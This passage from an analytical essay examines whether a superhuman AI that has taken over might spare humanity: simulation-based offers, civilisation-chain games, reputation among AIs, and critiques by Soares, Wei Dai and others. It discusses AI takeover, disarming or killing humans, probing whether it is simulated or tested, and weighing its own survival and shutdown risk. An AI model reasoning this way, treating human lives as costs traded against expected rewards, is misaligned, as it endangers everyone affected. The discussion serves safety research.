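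But he also thinks simulating a civilisation that runs huge computers might take too many resources, so the simulators might stop the program just as its inhabitants reached that stage. A superhuman AI that expected this would gain little by being kind. IEET's *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near* adds that when any level of simulation ends, everything inside it ends too. If there were ten levels above an AI, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of ending in a given year, the AI would face a nearly 10 per cent risk of being ended that year, however it behaved.

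### A chain of ever stronger civilisations

A game described on the Effective Altruism Forum leads to a similar conclusion without simulations. Civilisation B discovers a weaker civilisation, A. If B is kind, each gets a payoff of 2. If B is selfish, B gets 3 and A, which cannot retaliate, gets nothing. Later a stronger civilisation, C, discovers B and faces the same choice, then D discovers C, and so on.

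If all of them are selfish, each one in the middle of the chain gets 3 from the civilisation below and nothing from the one above. If all are kind, each gets 4. The game's author proposes that each civilisation should treat the next weaker one as that one treated whoever was below it. B then gains 1 by robbing A but loses 2 if C turns up, so kindness pays if the chance *p* of meeting someone stronger satisfies

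2*p* > 1.

Universal selfishness is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by changing alone. The author expects civilisations to move to the kinder equilibrium because all of them do better there, but each has to believe the others will move too.

The rule doesn't quite work as stated. Suppose B has robbed A. C is supposed to rob B and would gain 1 by doing so. But D would then see that C had robbed someone weaker and would rob C, so C would lose 2. C would do better to forgive B, and if B expects forgiveness, it will rob A. Repairing the rule requires D to excuse a robbery that the victim deserved, so D must know how B behaved as well as how C did. D would need a long and honest record, which the strong would have good reason to falsify.

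This kindness also requires uncertainty about who is strongest. A civilisation that knew it was at the top would have nobody to fear. If the next one down knew this too, it would expect to be robbed whatever it did, so it would rob whoever was below it, and kindness would collapse all the way down the chain.

Even a repaired rule might not protect humans, because there are animals below them in the hierarchy. An AI that treated people as people treat chickens could claim to be following the rule exactly. The author leaves open which creatures the rule covers. If it covers chickens, humans have a selfish reason to treat them better before a stronger AI arrives.

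### Offers to merciful AIs

Alexey Turchin, who studies risks of human extinction, wrote a message to any future AI that might read it. He gives the AI selfish reasons not to exterminate humanity. For example, it may be in a simulation built to test it, or it may one day meet alien AIs that disapprove of what it did. But an AI could read the message and not believe that anyone may be watching.

In 2024 David Matolcsi proposed that humans give a superhuman AI some evidence that it may be watched, by promising to run simulations of their own. If humanity builds safe superhuman AI and spreads through space, it would simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. In some of them, an AI that didn't care about humans would take over. The simulators would reveal themselves and give that AI ten real planets if it prevented anyone from building a rival, otherwise left the humans alone, and altered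 its own code so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it harmed the humans, or tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before altering its code, it would get at most a computer to run on.

An AI that took over in reality could not tell its situation from the simulated ones. Suppose it values all planets equally and assigns probability *q* to being in one of these simulations. It loses one planet by sparing humans if its world is real, and gains ten if its world is simulated. It therefore spares them if 10*q* > 1 − *q*, which means *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

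Matolcsi would ask more of an AI that mainly wanted to survive. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that served humans and protected the original AI. An AI that only spared humans would have a 50 per cent chance of survival, and one that refused to cooperate would have at most a 25 per cent chance. Suppose an AI thinks its world is equally likely to be real or simulated. In a real world, it expects to survive for certain if it keeps power and with a 95 per cent chance if it hands power over. Its overall chance of survival is 97.5 per cent if it hands over power, 75 per cent if it only spares humans and at most 62.5 per cent if it harms them.

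He wants these to be offers, not threats, so he would make sure that even an uncooperative AI was better off for having been simulated. His reasons are mainly moral, but a clever agent might also refuse on principle to give in to threats, so that nobody has a reason to make them.

Simulators kind enough to reward mercy may be the least likely to run such tests, since an AI could kill everyone in the simulation. Matolcsi suggests filling it with actors from outside or unconscious imitations of people, or giving its inhabitants an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had lived. Bostrom is not sure that anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. He also mentions a moral ban on simulating people as one reason advanced civilisations might not do it.

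A related proposal, the karma test, is for an AI that thinks humans almost never succeed in building safe AI and so doubts that friendly simulators exist. In a karma test, the simulators edit the AI's mind until it accepts false mathematics and logic and concludes from them that nobody could be above it. If it still treats the weak kindly, they reward it. An AI that knew about karma tests could never prove that it was unobserved. But it would also have to wonder whether the simulators had tampered with the reasoning that led it to be merciful.

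### How likely a watcher would have to be

The chance an AI needs to see depends on what mercy costs it. Let *q* now be the chance that a watcher will judge the AI by its mercy, *L* what it loses by failing the test, and *c* the cost of sparing humans. The AI spares them if

*q* × *L* > *c*.

The table assumes that an AI that fails loses everything it has or could get. The figures for delay come from Matolcsi, who starts from Toby Ord's estimate of how quickly the universe's expansion puts galaxies out of reach.

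| What sparing humans costs the AI | Chance of a watcher needed |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| A year's delay in spreading through space | 1 in 5 billion |
| The same delay, with aliens expanding towards it | Up to 1 in 100 million |
| An extra 1 in 10,000 risk that humans shut it down | 1 in 10,000 |

If an AI thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that someone stronger was watching, it would accept the delay from leaving humans their sunlight, but not the extra risk of being shut down. Living humans might well pose a risk that large, because they could build a rival AI.

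The AI could reduce the risk by disarming humans first, which Matolcsi's terms allow. This protection might therefore become easier to provide as the AI grew stronger, while human leverage would shrink. Humans would be in most danger during the takeover. Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a hurry might kill a great many people if that improved its chance of winning, because losing a few planets as a penalty would matter little compared with gaining the rest of the universe.

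For the same reason, an AI that wanted as many planets as possible would not accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of being shut down and losing billions of galaxies in exchange for ten planets. Matolcsi would raise the reward to cover the AI's losses from delay. To cover the risk of shutdown as well, the simulators would have to offer at least a ten-thousandth of everything the AI could hope to own, and more if the AI thought it was probably not in a simulation.

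### Who would pay

Nate Soares criticises hopes of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. One is that an AI bent on making paperclips might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. This hope relies on logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons as it does. Two such agents can cooperate even when each could cheat, because each knows that if it cheats, the other will too. Soares thinks that they cooperate only when they gain by it, and that an AI that has beaten humanity gains nothing from being generous to it.

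Matolcsi's plan avoids this problem by having civilisations that succeeded give up resources on behalf of those that failed. In the discussion that followed, Soares questioned whether enough civilisations would succeed. On one interpretation of quantum physics, history constantly splits into branches, and humans may survive in some. But if survival from here is as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, there are 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², failures for each success. Even by trading away everything they owned, the survivors could then hardly obtain a single star for their dead counterparts.

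The odds are much better if any civilisation that faced the same danger might pay. Suppose one in a thousand succeeds and saving each failed one costs ten planets. Each success then has to pay 9,990 planets to save 999 failures, which is a tiny share of even one galaxy. Soares allowed that distant aliens might insure one another in this way, though he expected the premiums to be high.

Soares also argued that simulators would be very bad at guessing which AIs to simulate, because so many are possible. Matolcsi offered to bet on it, and while they were agreeing on terms, Soares conceded that this difficulty wouldn't necessarily prevent the trade. For example, the simulators could wait until a real species in their part of space was about to lose control to an AI, then make their offer to that AI.

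Another critic, Wei Dai, doubted that anyone today could bind the survivors to keep the promise. They would already be safe, and some might prefer to fill the planets with happy people. Matolcsi compares the promise to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, which a rich adult might well honour. His proposal requires only a few survivors to keep the promise, provided that the rest let them.

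An uncaring AI that had won elsewhere could also run simulations and reward ruthlessness in them. The rewards, unlike the simulations, would take substantial resources. Matolcsi replies that an AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one planet to gain one, while many people would gladly give up ten to save the Earth.

### Watchers who want something else

Blaise Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence because they had so much to gain if they were right. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. A similar difficulty arises with simulators, who might be comparing designs for solar collectors, developing a video game or looking for the best way to get rid of humans. IEET mentions speculation that people should fight more religious wars to keep their simulators interested.

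If *q*′ is the chance of a watcher who would penalise mercy and *L*′ is what the AI would lose to it, the AI should spare humans only if

*q* × *L* − *q*′ × *L*′ > *c*.

If watchers who would reward mercy and watchers who would punish it are equally likely and equally powerful, they cancel out and the AI does what it would have done anyway. But if sparing humans means giving up only Earth's sunlight, and either kind of watcher could take everything the AI has, mercy is worthwhile once the merciful kind is more likely by about five in ten billion. It might be, because some people have publicly said they would reward mercy, and few watchers would want humans dead for its own sake. However, a watcher who cared only about efficiency might penalize an AI for leaving a planet unused. Nobody knows how to estimate the difference in likelihood anywhere near that precisely.

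An AI might also believe in a watcher whose standards suited it. Many slaveholders in the American South sincerely expected God to judge them, and they found passages in the Bible that seemed to permit slavery.

Bostrom (2024) suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that the watchers' preferences or agreements might amount to norms. The cosmic host is whatever powers have the most influence over reality at large, which could include alien civilisations, their AIs, simulators or gods. Bostrom thinks humans may have both moral and selfish reasons to build an AI that follows the host's norms. Such an AI would treat humans decently if the norms protected the weak. But he also says that it may be wrong and unwise to care only about the welfare of humans and other creatures on Earth, so the norms might sometimes require humans to give way. In earlier notes he hoped that AI would look after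 its human parents in their old age, but added that "a little might go a long way".

*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that all this depends on poorly supported assumptions about what superhuman AIs would want, whether aliens would try to expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. If they did not, powerful watchers might exist but share no norms.

An AI might also work out that it was not in a simulation. Matolcsi expects it to become more confident of this as it spreads through space, because simulating so much would take more and more computing power. He therefore asks it to commit itself before it finds out, and under his proposal an AI that checks first would get no reward. This is a demanding request, because the AI would have to make a permanent change to its own goals and pass it on to every successor, which human engineers cannot yet do reliably.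 Current models often recognise clumsy tests, but ruling out a perfect one would be much harder.

### A reputation among AIs

The watchers could be other AIs in the same world. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) mostly argues for AIs so closely tied to particular people that they count those people's welfare as partly their own, which would be a form of care. But he also gives a reason for restraint that doesn't require care. An AI that discards humans once they are weak shows that it keeps its commitments only while the balance of power gives it a reason to, so other AIs should trust it less. They might also want protection from their own successors, because "today's frontier AI is tomorrow's legacy model".

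Suppose an AI would gain 5 by taking what humans have, and its dealings with other AIs are worth 100. Robbing humans would leave it worse off if the other AIs then cut those dealings by more than 5 per cent. Whether they did would depend on what they inferred about it from the robbery. People don't usually think a butcher is less likely to repay a loan because of how he treats pigs. Other AIs might likewise not think an AI less trustworthy for robbing humans, especially if they were robbing humans themselves.

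The strong have sometimes been punished for mistreating the weak, though rarely in time to protect their victims. In 1885 the European powers accepted King Leopold II of Belgium as ruler of the Congo, where his agents later used terror to make villagers collect rubber. Missionaries and campaigners publicised the abuses, and foreign governments pressed Belgium, which took the colony from him in 1908. By then millions of people had probably died. Many of Leopold's critics pitied his victims, and AIs concerned only about their own safety might not have intervened. Hendrycks acknowledges that reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent.

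He proposes another penalty that could apply even to an AI with no equals. Future communities may be able to restore minds from stored records, and they will have to choose which ones deserve the computing power. Minds that recklessly harmed others would get less of it or stay in storage. The penalty would be easy to impose, since leaving a dangerous mind in storage saves resources. It would also matter less whether the AI is in a simulation. If it is, someone may be checking its conduct now, and if it is not, it is leaving evidence for someone to check later. But an AI that expected to keep power forever, or did not mind being switched off once it had achieved its goal, would have little reason to fear this penalty.

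### What being spared might amount to

An AI hoping for a watcher's reward would show humans only as much mercy as the reward required. Matolcsi would give ten planets to an AI that left humans alone, with deductions for anyone it killed, and up to ten more for improvements to the Earth that people welcomed. He would still give two planets to an AI that kept some humans alive and free, or that killed everyone but first copied their minds into a pleasant virtual world. An AI would choose one of these two-planet options if the extra profit were worth more than eight planets.

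On his best terms, humans would keep the Earth and run most of their own affairs, much as they would under Tegmark's "protector god". With resources and some say, they would come close to an intermediate role. But they could not build another powerful AI and would have no say in what happened beyond Earth.

A watcher that required only that humanity survive might accept a token population. An AI that expected later communities to rebuild people from records might even think that killing people did them little harm if it kept the records. Hendrycks rejects this reasoning because a living person preserves what matters about them far better than any archive could. He wants restoration only as a safety net for when ordinary life fails.
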